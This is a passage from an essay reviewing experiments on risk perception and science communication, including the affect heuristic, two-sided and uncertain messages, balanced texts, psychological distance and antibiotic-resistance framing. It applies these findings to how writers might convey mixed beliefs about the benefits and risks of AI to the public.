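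Alhakami and Slovic's data also fit an explanation that doesn't involve feelings. Someone asked to rate the risk of antibiotics may weigh the lives they save against the harm they do and report a low net risk. Ratings made this way would show the same correlation.

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested whether perceived risk and benefit are negatively correlated only because people rate them side by side. They randomly assigned 602 young Swedish adults to rate 64 activities, such as skydiving, vaccination and buying stocks, for risk, for benefit or for both. The correlation between the average ratings was −0.85 in the group that rated both, and −0.86 between the risk ratings of one group and the benefit ratings of another. Rating the two side by side therefore doesn't cause the correlation, but people who rate only risk can still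 mentally subtract the benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber also used separate groups and found that risk and benefit ratings were unrelated, so the wording of the question and the choice of items probably matter more than whether one person gives both ratings.

### Ratings under time pressure

Finucane and colleagues put people under time pressure to test whether the correlation between their judgments of risk and benefit comes from calculation or feeling. Working out a net risk takes time, so if people calculate, time pressure should make them do it less and weaken the correlation. If they consult a feeling, time pressure should make them rely on it more and strengthen the correlation.

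In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on 7-point scales. About half could take as long as they liked. The others watched a clock run down and had 5.2 seconds for each item, after which the computer beeped until they answered.

| Correlation between risk and benefit | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
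| Group averages, compared across items | −0.62 | −0.69 |
| One person's ratings, compared across items (mean) | −0.33 | −0.45 |
| Different people's ratings of one item (mean) | −0.12 | −0.37 |

The upper two rows leave out cigarettes and solar power because their extreme ratings strongly influence the averages. All three correlations became more negative under pressure. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation between different people's ratings fell from 0.07 to −0.71. These results support the affect heuristic, but the groups had only 28 and 26 people, and the difference in the middle row was borderline statistically significant.

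The bottom row matters most for public opinion about AI because it compares different people's ratings of the same thing. The much stronger correlations around −0.8 come from average ratings of many technologies. They show that the public tends to see riskier technologies as less useful, but not that a person who fears AI more than her neighbour does will also expect less good from it. Among the students who could take their time, the tendency for those who saw more risk in an item to see less benefit in it was weak for most items and absent for a few.

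People also differ in how strongly they show the pattern. Skagerlund and colleagues calculated the correlation between each person's risk and benefit ratings. The mean was −0.50, with a wide spread. In a second study, they linked the strength of the pattern mainly to cognitive reflection, the ability to notice and override an intuitive error.

### Information about one attribute

Finucane and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 213 students at the University of Oregon, to test whether changing people's minds about risk also changes their minds about benefit. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's three texts all presented either the risks as high, the risks as low, the benefits as high or the benefits as low.

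The high-risk text about nuclear power described radioactive waste, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the danger that someone might turn plutonium into weapons. It did not discuss benefits, but the instructions stated that the technologies also had benefits and that the texts would not cover them for now. Readers therefore had little reason to conclude from the omission that there were none.

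The low-risk text about nuclear power lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it covered only the industry's safety record, the federal inspectors at each plant and the plants' sturdy design.

Individual readers were much less predictable than these averages suggest. Each student read three texts, which gave the researchers 657 cases (which implies 219 students rather than 213). The text moved the rating it was about in the intended direction in only half of these cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. An average shift of nearly a point can therefore come from a minority of readers who change their ratings a lot.

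### The replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this second experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), using the original texts and far more people. They analysed answers from 1,552 participants, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, and registered their analysis plan in advance. As before, participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read texts of one of the four kinds, and then rated the risks and benefits again. The table shows the average change in the rating that the text did not address.

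| What the texts told readers | Rating not addressed | Prediction | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | benefit | falls | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | benefit | rises | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | risk | falls | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | risk | rises | −0.14 |

The alarming and reassuring texts moved benefit ratings 1.75 points apart, although both kinds were only about risk. This comparison is stronger evidence than any single row because people may change their answers a little simply from being asked twice, and that would happen after both kinds of text.

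The last row contradicts the prediction. The low-benefit text about natural gas, for example, said that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or running motors. Such texts made people think the technologies were much less beneficial, but perceived risk fell slightly instead of rising. Finucane and colleagues had seen the same exception in their results for nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not stir much feeling. Or people may have noticed that technologies with little benefit are seldom very dangerous, which is the positive relationship between risk and benefit that Finucane and colleagues expect in the real world.

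Texts about risk also changed risk ratings more than texts about benefit changed benefit ratings. Based on the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model, the high and low texts produced a difference of about 2.8 points in risk ratings, compared with about 2.3 in benefit ratings. Texts about risk also affected benefit ratings more than texts about benefit affected risk ratings, where the difference was only about half a point. But this second gap comes mainly from the low-benefit texts. When the researchers looked only at texts that called the risk or the benefit high, they found no clear evidence that the link between the two ratings was stronger for risk information.

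### Is feeling the cause?

Efendic and colleagues showed that information about one attribute, risk or benefit, changes judgments of the other. They say this does not prove the affect heuristic. Neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that the information changes the second judgment by changing how people feel.

Keller and colleagues (2006), cited by Efendić and colleagues, looked at feeling more directly. They raised people's estimates of risk by showing them photographs of houses in flooded regions. The photographs may also have raised these estimates by reminding people that floods happen. According to this availability explanation, people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. In later research, Efendić found that changing what people recall affected their risk judgments more than changing their feelings did.

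Findings on how mood affects the inverse correlation between perceived risk and benefit are mixed. Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) found a stronger correlation among people in a bad mood, but Efendic and colleagues, in the American half of the replication, found a slightly stronger one among people in a more pleasant mood. The two studies may not conflict, because few of Efendic and colleagues' participants felt bad, and they measured mood without trying to change it.

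People may simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". They would then be answering the same question twice, once in reverse, and the inverse correlation would partly reflect how they interpret the words. Efendic and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

Some readers may also have reasonably inferred risks from benefits, or benefits from risks. The high-benefit text about nuclear power said that a country could produce it without depending on distant countries for oil. A reader could reasonably conclude that nuclear power makes her country safer, and so lower her risk rating. The high-risk text described waste that someone will have to guard for thousands of years, which sounds expensive as well as dangerous, so a reader could reasonably lower her benefit rating too.

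The low-benefit texts did not raise perceived risk, although several of these explanations predict that they would. If people subtract benefits from risks, a smaller benefit should leave a larger net risk. Perceived risk should also rise if people treat "risk" and "benefit" as opposites or judge both by a single feeling. None of the explanations fits the whole pattern without an extra assumption, such as that risks arouse stronger feelings than benefits do.

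The pattern does not hold for every technology either. Efendic and colleagues cite *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars* (Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2019) as a study that failed to find it. Among 1,484 people, those with negative feelings about ordinary driving saw both more risk and more benefit in self-driving cars. Perhaps people who dislike driving are wary of any car but would still be glad not to have to drive. Feelings seem to have influenced both judgments, but a single good-or-bad impression would have raised one and lowered the other.

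The cause matters in practice to anyone writing about AI. If a frightening tone lowers perceived benefit, a calmer tone might prevent this. If readers instead infer lower benefit from the facts in the text, a calm text with the same facts would also lower perceived benefit, and the writer would have to discuss the benefits explicitly.

### What a warning could do to perceived benefit

Suppose that A, who rates AI's benefits at 9 and its risks at 8, writes a short article about only the risks. Her readers initially rate the benefits at 6 on average. If they react to AI as the participants in the replication reacted to the three older technologies, that average will fall to about 5. A wanted to change only their view of the risks, and everything she wrote may be true, but their average rating of the benefits would then be about 4 points below hers instead of 3.

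If A had rated the benefits at 4, the same article would have brought readers closer to her opinion. The problem is greatest for people with mixed beliefs, because they think the benefits are large and a warning makes the benefits look smaller to readers.

An article about the benefits alone would have a similar drawback. Perceived risk fell by 0.62 after people read the high-benefit texts, so following Ng's advice to win people over with useful applications might also make them less worried about losing control of AI. Reassuring people about safety could also make AI seem more useful, which gives companies another reason to do it. A sceptic who argues that AI is mostly hype, however, should not expect to make readers more afraid of it.

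These figures are only a rough guide, since nobody in these experiments read about AI. The participants had lived with natural gas and food preservatives all their lives. Many people know less about advanced AI, so a single text might change their views more, but they might also have firm opinions about AI companies or politics that a text could not easily shift. A nuclear meltdown is a regional disaster, so an estimate of how people react to reading about one may not apply to a warning of human extinction.

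The participants also gave their second ratings right after reading the text. Skagerlund and colleagues mention a study in which people rated risks and benefits twice, two years apart, and gave moderately stable answers. If opinions are that stable, the effect of one paragraph may fade quickly. Repeated headlines with the same slant could have a more lasting effect, but these experiments did not test this.

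Participants rated each technology only "in general", so the results do not cover timing or conditions, and they cannot show whether a warning makes readers more eager for a national race, as Karnofsky fears.

It is also unclear whether a writer can prevent the spill-over by mentioning both risks and benefits. Efendic and colleagues collected data that might have helped answer this, from 192 additional participants in the British half of their study who read about both the risks and the benefits of each technology. The researchers left this group out of the analysis because a text about both could not test how information about one affects the other.

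## Experiments with messages that give both sides or admit uncertainty

A writer who fears that a warning will make AI seem less useful can also describe its benefits. Many communicators hesitate to do this because they expect a message to be less effective if it concedes a point or admits doubt. Whether they are right depends on their goal, since a text can succeed at one goal and fail at another. They may want readers to adopt their position (persuasion), to believe them and their facts (trust), or to be able to state the writer's position and reasons correctly (comprehension).

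### Mentioning an objection and answering it

A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its author's position, while a two-sided message also gives arguments against it. Suppose a campaigner writes a leaflet calling for strict safety tests for AI. The leaflet is one-sided if she only describes the dangers of untested systems. If she also mentions that tests might delay new medicines but doesn't answer this objection, the leaflet is two-sided and non-refutational. If she answers that the delay would be short, it is two-sided and refutational.

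In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled the experiments on such messages in a meta-analysis. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) summarizes the results as correlations between the version people read and how far it persuaded them. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of +0.08 across 42 studies, while non-refutational messages were less persuasive, with an average of −0.05 across 65 studies.

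Both effects are small. If half of all readers accepted the campaigner's conclusion, a correlation of +0.08 would mean that about 54% of those who read the refutational leaflet accepted it, compared with 46% of those who read the one-sided leaflet. A correlation of −0.05 would mean about 47.5% for the non-refutational leaflet and 52.5% for the one-sided one. Results vary widely between studies, so she could not count on her own leaflet having either effect. Across all 107 comparisons, with both kinds of two-sided message combined, the average effect is almost exactly zero.

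The order of the three types seems fairly reliable. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same order in an experiment with 17 different messages, which makes it less likely that the result came from something odd about a single message.

Someone with mixed beliefs who thinks AI may bring enormous benefits can't honestly refute the claim that it will. If she simply states the benefits and the risks, her message resembles the non-refutational type, which is slightly less persuasive than a one-sided message. But she can accept a fact and still dispute the conclusion others draw from it. For example, if she wants AI companies to slow down, others may object that the benefits are too large to delay. She can agree that they are large and reply that most of them will still be available in ten years, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. O'Keefe's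 averages do not show whether this kind of reply works as well as denying the objection outright.

She may also want readers to share her mixed belief rather than support a single conclusion. In that case, her text could help them see both the benefits and the risks and still look like a failure in an experiment that measures only their support for slowing down.

O'Keefe also reports that messages that stated their conclusion explicitly were more persuasive than messages that left readers to work it out, with a correlation of about +0.10 across 17 studies. One of these studies compared public service announcements about AIDS with and without a recommendation to use condoms. There was no sign that explicit conclusions worked less well with less educated people or with people who disagreed at first. These results bear on the advice of Soares and Karnofsky, and give some support to Soares's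 preference for saying the alarming thing plainly, although advice to use a condom is much easier to accept than a prediction that everyone will die.

Messages that laid out their supporting arguments more completely also did better, with a correlation of about +0.14 across 18 studies. This supports Karnofsky's aim of teaching people how AI could become dangerous, not only that it could. The effect is also larger than the penalty for leaving an objection unanswered, so explaining the risks fully might offset what a writer loses by mentioning AI's benefits.

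Two-sided messages seem to affect trust differently from agreement. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) cites a robust body of research in which people found two-sided messages more trustworthy than one-sided ones, other things being equal. The same text could therefore gain trust and lose agreement, because an author who admits a point against her own position gives readers a reason to believe her but also a reason to disagree.

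### Giving a range or saying "uncertain"

Honest statements about AI risk also have to convey uncertainty. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 1% to 25%. A writer can give only the 10%, add a range, or say in words that nobody really knows.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 participants in total, on how these options affect trust. The experiments dealt with uncertainty about present and past facts that someone could in principle find out, such as how many people are out of work.

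In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group got a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also got a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group got the figure and a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

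On a 7-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two is small enough to be due to chance. Average trust in the report's writers was 4.55 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the sentence.

The next table combines the four experiments. Each figure is a difference from the group that read nothing about uncertainty, divided by the typical spread of people's answers. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

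| Outcome | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

This does not quite show that numbers are better than words, because only the range gave the size of the uncertainty, about 5% either way in the unemployment text. People who read the sentence had to guess, and some may have imagined something much worse. A sentence saying that the figure was accurate to within about one part in twenty might have worked as well as the range.

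Readers seem to have paid more attention to whether a number was uncertain than to how uncertain it was. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range for some participants, and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot" for others. These changes had no clear effect on how uncertain the number seemed and only small, uneven effects on trust. The researchers suggest that, without context, people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow. If the same is true of AI, a writer who gives a range of 1% to 25% would also need to explain that the range is unusually wide.

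The third experiment tested more subtle wording in a news article, which reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Writing "an estimated 116,000" didn't make the number seem more uncertain to people, so readers probably won't notice when a writer relies on "estimated" to signal uncertainty. Adding a range of 17,000 to 215,000 next to the figure made it seem more uncertain without clearly reducing trust in it. Trust in the number fell when the article expressed the same range as "±99,000", or gave the range without the central figure.

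The researchers then ran an experiment on the BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who read that the rate was between 3.7% and 4.1% found the figure slightly more uncertain than those who read only that it was 3.9%, but they trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist about as much. These readers had chosen to take part and already thought well of the statisticians, and the range was narrow, so this was a fairly easy test of whether stating uncertainty preserves trust.

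Van der Bles and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to rely less on a figure after learning that it is uncertain, so a fall in trust in a number is not always bad. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe should want readers to treat the figure as rough. It would be worse for her if readers decided that she was incompetent or dishonest, and the table suggests that giving a range hardly causes this on average.

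Some people can react badly even when the average reaction doesn't show it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies that gave people ranges for environmental health risks. Depending on the study, 25% to 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as the opposite.

### Uncertain forecasts

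People may expect more uncertainty in estimates about the future, such as those of AI risk, and forgive it more easily. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested this during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023).

They first showed 10,519 people in 12 countries a present-day estimate that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale, and adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence clearly reduced trust in the people who had produced the number, by 0.12 points. The sample was large enough to detect effects too small to matter much in practice.

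In a second study, 2,309 people in the United Kingdom read either an estimate of current daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some participants also saw its range, 371 to 1,081. People who saw no mention of uncertainty still thought the forecast less certain than the current figure, but they did not trust it less. Giving a range had no significant effect on trust for either the estimate or the forecast. The sentence again lowered trust in the number, though not in its source.

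This is encouraging for people who publish forecasts, but forecasting next week's deaths is very different from forecasting human extinction. Epidemiologists calculated the Covid-19 range from models, and readers could soon compare it with what happened. The range for AI mostly reflects disagreement between researchers, and readers may react worse to disagreement than to a margin of error. In their 2022 paper, Kerr and colleagues mention that some experiments found a loss of credibility when they expressed uncertainty through conflicting or changing information.

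The evidence on forecasts is also mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment from the pandemic in which people who saw a range for future deaths reported less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. The researchers who ran it thought a range might be more honest but would reduce public confidence.

### Balanced texts about vaccines and nuclear power

Most of these experiments changed one sentence or one number, but a communicator with a mixed belief has to change the whole text. Kerr and colleagues tested the effect of doing so by rewriting official texts that were meant to persuade. They followed five recommendations for communicating evidence: inform people instead of persuading them, give benefits and risks in proportion to the evidence, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misconceptions in advance.

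The first experiment took place in April 2021, before the United Kingdom offered Covid-19 vaccines to most adults under 50. The researchers compared the answers of 1,959 unvaccinated people. About half read a text adapted from the National Health Service website, which encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines safe and effective. The others read a balanced version that presented vaccination as a personal choice. It gave results from a typical clinical trial, said how often side effects occurred, and admitted that nobody knew how long immunity would last.

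In the second experiment, 1,034 people read about plans for a new nuclear power plant. The persuasive version used the British government's arguments for building one, and the balanced version followed the same five recommendations. Participants in both experiments used 7-point scales to rate the information and the people who produced it.

| Average trust | Vaccines, persuasive | Vaccines, balanced | Nuclear, persuasive | Nuclear, balanced |
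|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the information | 5.28 | 5.39 | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| In its producers | 5.16 | 5.28 | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The differences for vaccines could be due to chance. Those for nuclear power are small but statistically significant.

Readers' earlier opinions explain much of the difference between the two topics. People who doubted that the vaccines were safe and effective trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, and so did people who were neutral or negative about nuclear power. People who already agreed with the official message trusted both versions about equally. Most participants in the vaccine experiment already favoured vaccines, so there were fewer sceptics to raise average trust in the balanced text. Only the most enthusiastic 14% of the vaccine sample trusted the persuasive text slightly more, and their trust in both versions was very high.

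Kerr and colleagues also measured reactance, the anger and mental counter-arguing that people may feel when a message seems to restrict their freedom to choose. On average, the balanced texts did not change reactance. But sceptics counter-argued less against the balanced texts on both topics and felt less anger at the one about vaccines.

The balanced and persuasive vaccine texts produced similar intentions to get vaccinated. But people who read the persuasive text about nuclear power were more supportive of a new plant than people who read the balanced one, even though they trusted their text less. This was true whatever they had thought of nuclear power beforehand. The researchers did not ask about support before people read the texts, so the persuasive text may have raised support, the balanced text may have lowered it, or both.

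*Informed decisions about public health and social measures*, an article from November 2025, claims that transparent communication does not undermine public trust and may increase it. The average results of Kerr and colleagues' two experiments fit that claim. But a campaigner judged by how many people support her policy might still choose the one-sided text, which would have been the right choice in the nuclear experiment.

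Both persuasive texts argued in favour of something, whereas many messages about AI are warnings. If people who disagree with a message value balance most, a balanced warning about AI should gain the most trust from people who like AI. This is a guess, because Kerr and colleagues did not test a persuasive text arguing against vaccines or nuclear power. Their texts also named no source, while readers of an essay by the head of an AI company may already have made up their minds about him.

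The experiments also cannot show which of the five recommendations mattered. The balanced vaccine text was nearly twice as long as the persuasive one (542 words against 289), though the nuclear texts were similar in length. A writer who mentions risks and benefits but follows none of the other advice may get a different result.

### Balanced information that divides readers

Balanced information can push people's views further apart, even on a technology they have barely heard of. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues found this in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). Most of the more than 1,800 Americans in their experiment knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, which is the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules.

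Kahan and his colleagues measured two aspects of participants' values: whether they preferred a society with clear ranks and authority or a more equal one, and whether they thought people should look after themselves or each other. They then randomly gave some participants a short text about the possible benefits and risks of nanotechnology and gave the others none. All participants said whether they expected the benefits to outweigh the risks or the reverse.

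People who didn't read the text gave similar answers whatever their values. Among those who read it, people who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility tended to say the benefits outweighed the risks, while people who favoured equality and mutual support tended to say the opposite. Kahan and his colleagues attribute this to "cultural cognition", the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's values.

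Because the researchers randomly chose who read the text, the text probably did cause the division. Why it did so is less clear, because they could not randomly assign people's values, and people with different values differ in other ways too. Someone who distrusts large companies has a sensible reason to give more weight to a paragraph about risks, since she expects companies to handle them badly. She and a reader who trusts companies could both be reasoning consistently from different starting beliefs, without bending the facts to fit a group identity.

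Later experiments suggest that giving both sides or admitting uncertainty does not always divide people. In van der Bles and colleagues' fourth experiment, about 1,050 people in the United Kingdom read an article saying that 101,000 more people had arrived from the European Union than had left. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the number less than people with positive attitudes did, but both groups reacted in the same way when the article included a range or a sentence about uncertainty. In Kerr and colleagues' experiments, the balanced texts narrowed the gap in trust between sceptics and supporters.

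Neither result refutes Kahan's. Both teams measured people's earlier opinions rather than their wider values, and their clearest results are about trust, whereas Kahan asked people to weigh benefits against risks. People can agree that a text is fair and still draw opposite conclusions from it. They can also interpret the same range differently. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which Americans' beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected where they thought the true value lay within an ambiguous range. A reader who hears that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 1% and 25% may believe whichever end she prefers.

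This kind of division would be a particular problem for anyone trying to convey a mixed belief. If half of the readers remember only the benefits and the other half only the risks, their average opinion may be close to the writer's, although hardly any of them share it. An experiment that reports only averages would not reveal this. Kahan's question also combines benefit and risk in a single rating. Having readers rate the two separately, and reporting the spread of answers as well as the average, would show whether they had taken in both the benefits and the risks.

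### Do readers understand the message?

These experiments provide the least evidence about comprehension, the outcome that matters most to someone who wants the public to know what she believes. Kerr and colleagues asked people whether they had understood the texts. Readers of the balanced vaccine text reported slightly more effort than readers of the persuasive text, but similar understanding. The two nuclear texts got similar ratings for clarity. But people can misjudge their own understanding. A reader may find every sentence easy and still wrongly conclude that the author opposes the technology. Van der Bles and colleagues came closer to testing comprehension in their first experiment by asking participants to recall the number they had just read, but remembering a number is only a small part of understanding a message.

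Extra detail about uncertainty can also confuse some people more than others. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which women saw a graph of how much breast cancer screening reduces deaths. A confidence interval (a range that reflects statistical uncertainty) confused women in the less educated groups and lowered their trust. Women in the more educated groups accepted it more readily and generally thought patients should see it.

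Leaving out detail also has risks. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Roughly a third said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines. Nearly all of this group blamed messages they could not understand, and most thought that important information was missing, including information about harms and uncertainties. These are people's own explanations, and some may have been sceptical for other reasons. The two complaints are also hard to address together, because a message that supplies the missing information will usually be longer and harder to follow.

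A better test of comprehension would ask readers to give the author's answers instead of their own. If an author rates AI's benefits at 9 and its risks at 8 and expects the benefits first, researchers could ask readers of her article how she would rate each and which she expects first, then count the correct answers. This would separate readers who misunderstood her from readers who understood her and disagreed, two groups that look the same in a study of persuasion.

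## Evidence on benefits that come now and harm that comes later

Readers who have understood a mixed belief should be able to say which part comes first. Suppose a writer expects decades of better medicine followed by a loss of control over AI. Her readers may dismiss the danger because it is far away or because they see little sign of it today. Psychologists have studied both reactions, mostly with climate change and Covid-19. Health campaigners have faced a similar problem with antibiotics, which cure people now but become less effective as people use them more.

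### Does distance make a danger vague?

According to construal level theory, people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. The theory covers four kinds of psychological distance: in time, in space, between oneself and other people, and between likely and unlikely events.

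A catastrophe that is decades away and has a 10% chance of happening is distant in two of these ways. If the theory is right, people will picture AI's early benefits in detail, such as a faster diagnosis, but its later dangers only as something bad that might happen. Readers might be left with a vague idea of the danger even if a writer explained it carefully, as Karnofsky recommends.

Hundreds of published experiments had tested the theory, but few researchers had tried to repeat them independently. Calderon and colleagues organised 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions to do so, with 11,775 participants. In the experiment on distance in time, 2,941 people imagined doing everyday things either tomorrow or next year, then chose between two descriptions of each, one about how people do it and one about why. For example, they could describe locking a door as "putting a key in the lock"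 or "securing the house".

People who imagined next year chose the abstract description for 9.41 of the 19 activities on average, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. This difference is 0.08 times the typical spread of people's answers, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 experiment. On the same measure, distance in space made a difference of 0.04 and likelihood 0.03, and both could be due to chance. In the likelihood experiment, people imagined helping a friend move house, which had either a 95% or a 5% chance of happening.

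The effect of distance between people was −0.27, opposite to the prediction. The abstract descriptions mostly sounded nicer than the concrete ones, and participants seem to have chosen the nicer description for a person who resembled them. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for valence, meaning how positive each description sounded. The same adjustment slightly raised the effect of distance in time, to 0.12.

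Supporters of the theory dispute the failed replication. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, argues that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the language used, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the attempts to create a sense of distance were confusing or too weak. It also reanalyzes some of the data and reports a new study, and both show an effect of distance in time. Inattention alone doesn't seem to explain the small result. About a fifth of participants in the time experiment failed a question about their instructions, and excluding them left the effect at 0.08, although it could then be due to chance.

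Communicators should therefore not assume that a later date makes a danger seem much more abstract. A year is also far shorter than the periods that matter for many mixed beliefs about AI, and describing a door abstractly is very different from ignoring a catastrophe. The replication did not measure concern or willingness to act, so even if the theory is wrong, people could still care less about distant harm for some other reason.

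### Making climate change feel closer

In opinion polls, most people say that climate change is already happening and that it affects places near them. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the evidence and finds little support for the assumption, often made by climate campaigners, that people do little because they see the problem as remote. People who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it. The usual remedy is to describe effects on the audience's own region and in its own lifetime, but making climate change feel closer does not reliably lead people to do more.

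The first of these findings may limit how far the others apply to AI. A message that makes a danger seem closer can't change much if most of its readers already think the danger is here. It could have more effect on people who believe that an AI catastrophe could only happen to their grandchildren.

Nearness may also change the reasons behind people's decisions without changing how many of them want action. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* reports two experiments in which some participants focused on climate change as near and others as distant. When they judged the risk and decided what to support, those with the near focus relied more on their fear, and those with the distant focus relied more on their scepticism.

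This could explain why campaigns that stress nearness have mixed results. A message about next year might persuade a frightened reader but not a calm one, and readers with few doubts about the science might respond well enough to a message about 2050. Doubts are common with AI, so a writer who describes a danger decades away may first have to answer readers who don't believe the AI systems involved are possible.

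An honest writer also can't make the harm seem nearer than they expect it to be. Amodei expects the dangerous period to come soon, so he can honestly stress its nearness. Someone who expects it in 30 years would mislead readers by doing the same, even if it would make them more concerned.

### Growth that looks small at first

A later harm may also seem unlikely because its cause looks small today. People tend to underestimate exponential growth because they expect it to follow a straight line, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. The table compares a quantity that doubles every four months with the straight line someone might draw after seeing it rise from 1 to 2.

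| Time since the start | Doubling every four months | Adding 1 every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 8 | 4 |
| 2 years | 64 | 7 |
| 3 years | 512 | 10 |

After one year the straight line is too low by half, and after three years it is too low by a factor of about 50. The error also makes people overestimate how much warning they have. Suppose something becomes dangerous when this quantity reaches a certain level. One year before that happens, the quantity is at an eighth of that level, having grown by a sixteenth of the level in the past four months. A person who expects the same increase every four months will think the danger is four years and eight months away.

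*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies from late March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through the United States. Americans tended to think that infections were growing by the same number each day rather than multiplying, conservatives more so than liberals. Correcting this error increased support for social distancing without any argument for the policy, because people who understood how quickly infections could multiply saw more reason for it.

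Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes warnings about AI sound far-fetched. A writer who agrees could try a similar correction by giving the time left before a threshold instead of a growth rate, because readers can understand "one year, not almost five" without doing any mathematics.

However, the correction would teach readers less about AI than it did about the virus. In March 2020 people could see the number of infections doubling, and more infections meant more illness and death. With AI, a reader may accept the arithmetic and still doubt that progress will continue at the same rate, or that a system twice as capable is twice as dangerous. Informed people disagree about both points, and a lesson about doubling doesn't settle them. It could even lead readers to overestimate growth by extending the curve too far, since no quantity can double for ever.

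A virus also has no benefits that grow along with its harms. If readers learn that AI's abilities are growing exponentially, they may expect both better medicine and greater danger, which is close to what someone with mixed beliefs wants them to think. They may also conclude that their country has to develop these abilities first. Lammers and colleagues' results can't show which reaction would be more common.

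### Antibiotics, which help now and cause resistance later

Antibiotics are a closer parallel to the mixed belief. They save lives, but using them helps resistant bacteria survive and spread, so the drugs stop working. Specialists call the wider problem, which includes resistance in other microbes such as viruses and fungi, antimicrobial resistance. Anyone who warns about it has to explain that a valuable technology is causing a growing danger, without discouraging people from using it when they need it.

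The health charity Wellcome studied how to do this in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Thailand and Kenya. For *Reframing resistance* (2019), researchers interviewed experts, analysed news coverage and social media, surveyed 12,169 people and held 18 focus groups with people who regularly follow the news.

In the focus groups, the explanation that worked best was that resistance undermines modern medicine. Participants were struck by the idea of returning to a time when people died of infections that doctors can now treat. This message presents the later harm as the loss of a present benefit, so people who value antibiotics highly have more reason to worry. It may therefore avoid the problem in the affect heuristic experiments, in which a warning about risk made a technology seem less useful. Wellcome didn't ask people how beneficial they thought antibiotics were,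 so it couldn't check this.

Many participants wrongly thought that a person's body becomes resistant after taking too many antibiotics, and concluded that they were safe if they rarely took any. Those who knew that the bacteria become resistant understood that anyone could catch resistant bacteria. But a purely biological explanation made resistance sound like a natural process that nobody could stop. Adding that people and farms overuse antibiotics made the human cause clear. Participants found "overuse" clearer than "inappropriate use".

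These reactions support Karnofsky's view that people need to know how a danger arises. Nearly everyone in the focus groups could have agreed that resistance was bad, but those who misunderstood how it arises thought it was somebody else's problem. But Wellcome also found that people wanted a short explanation in ordinary words. Its recommended text explains the cause in two sentences, then covers the consequences and what people can do.

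### Now or in 2050?

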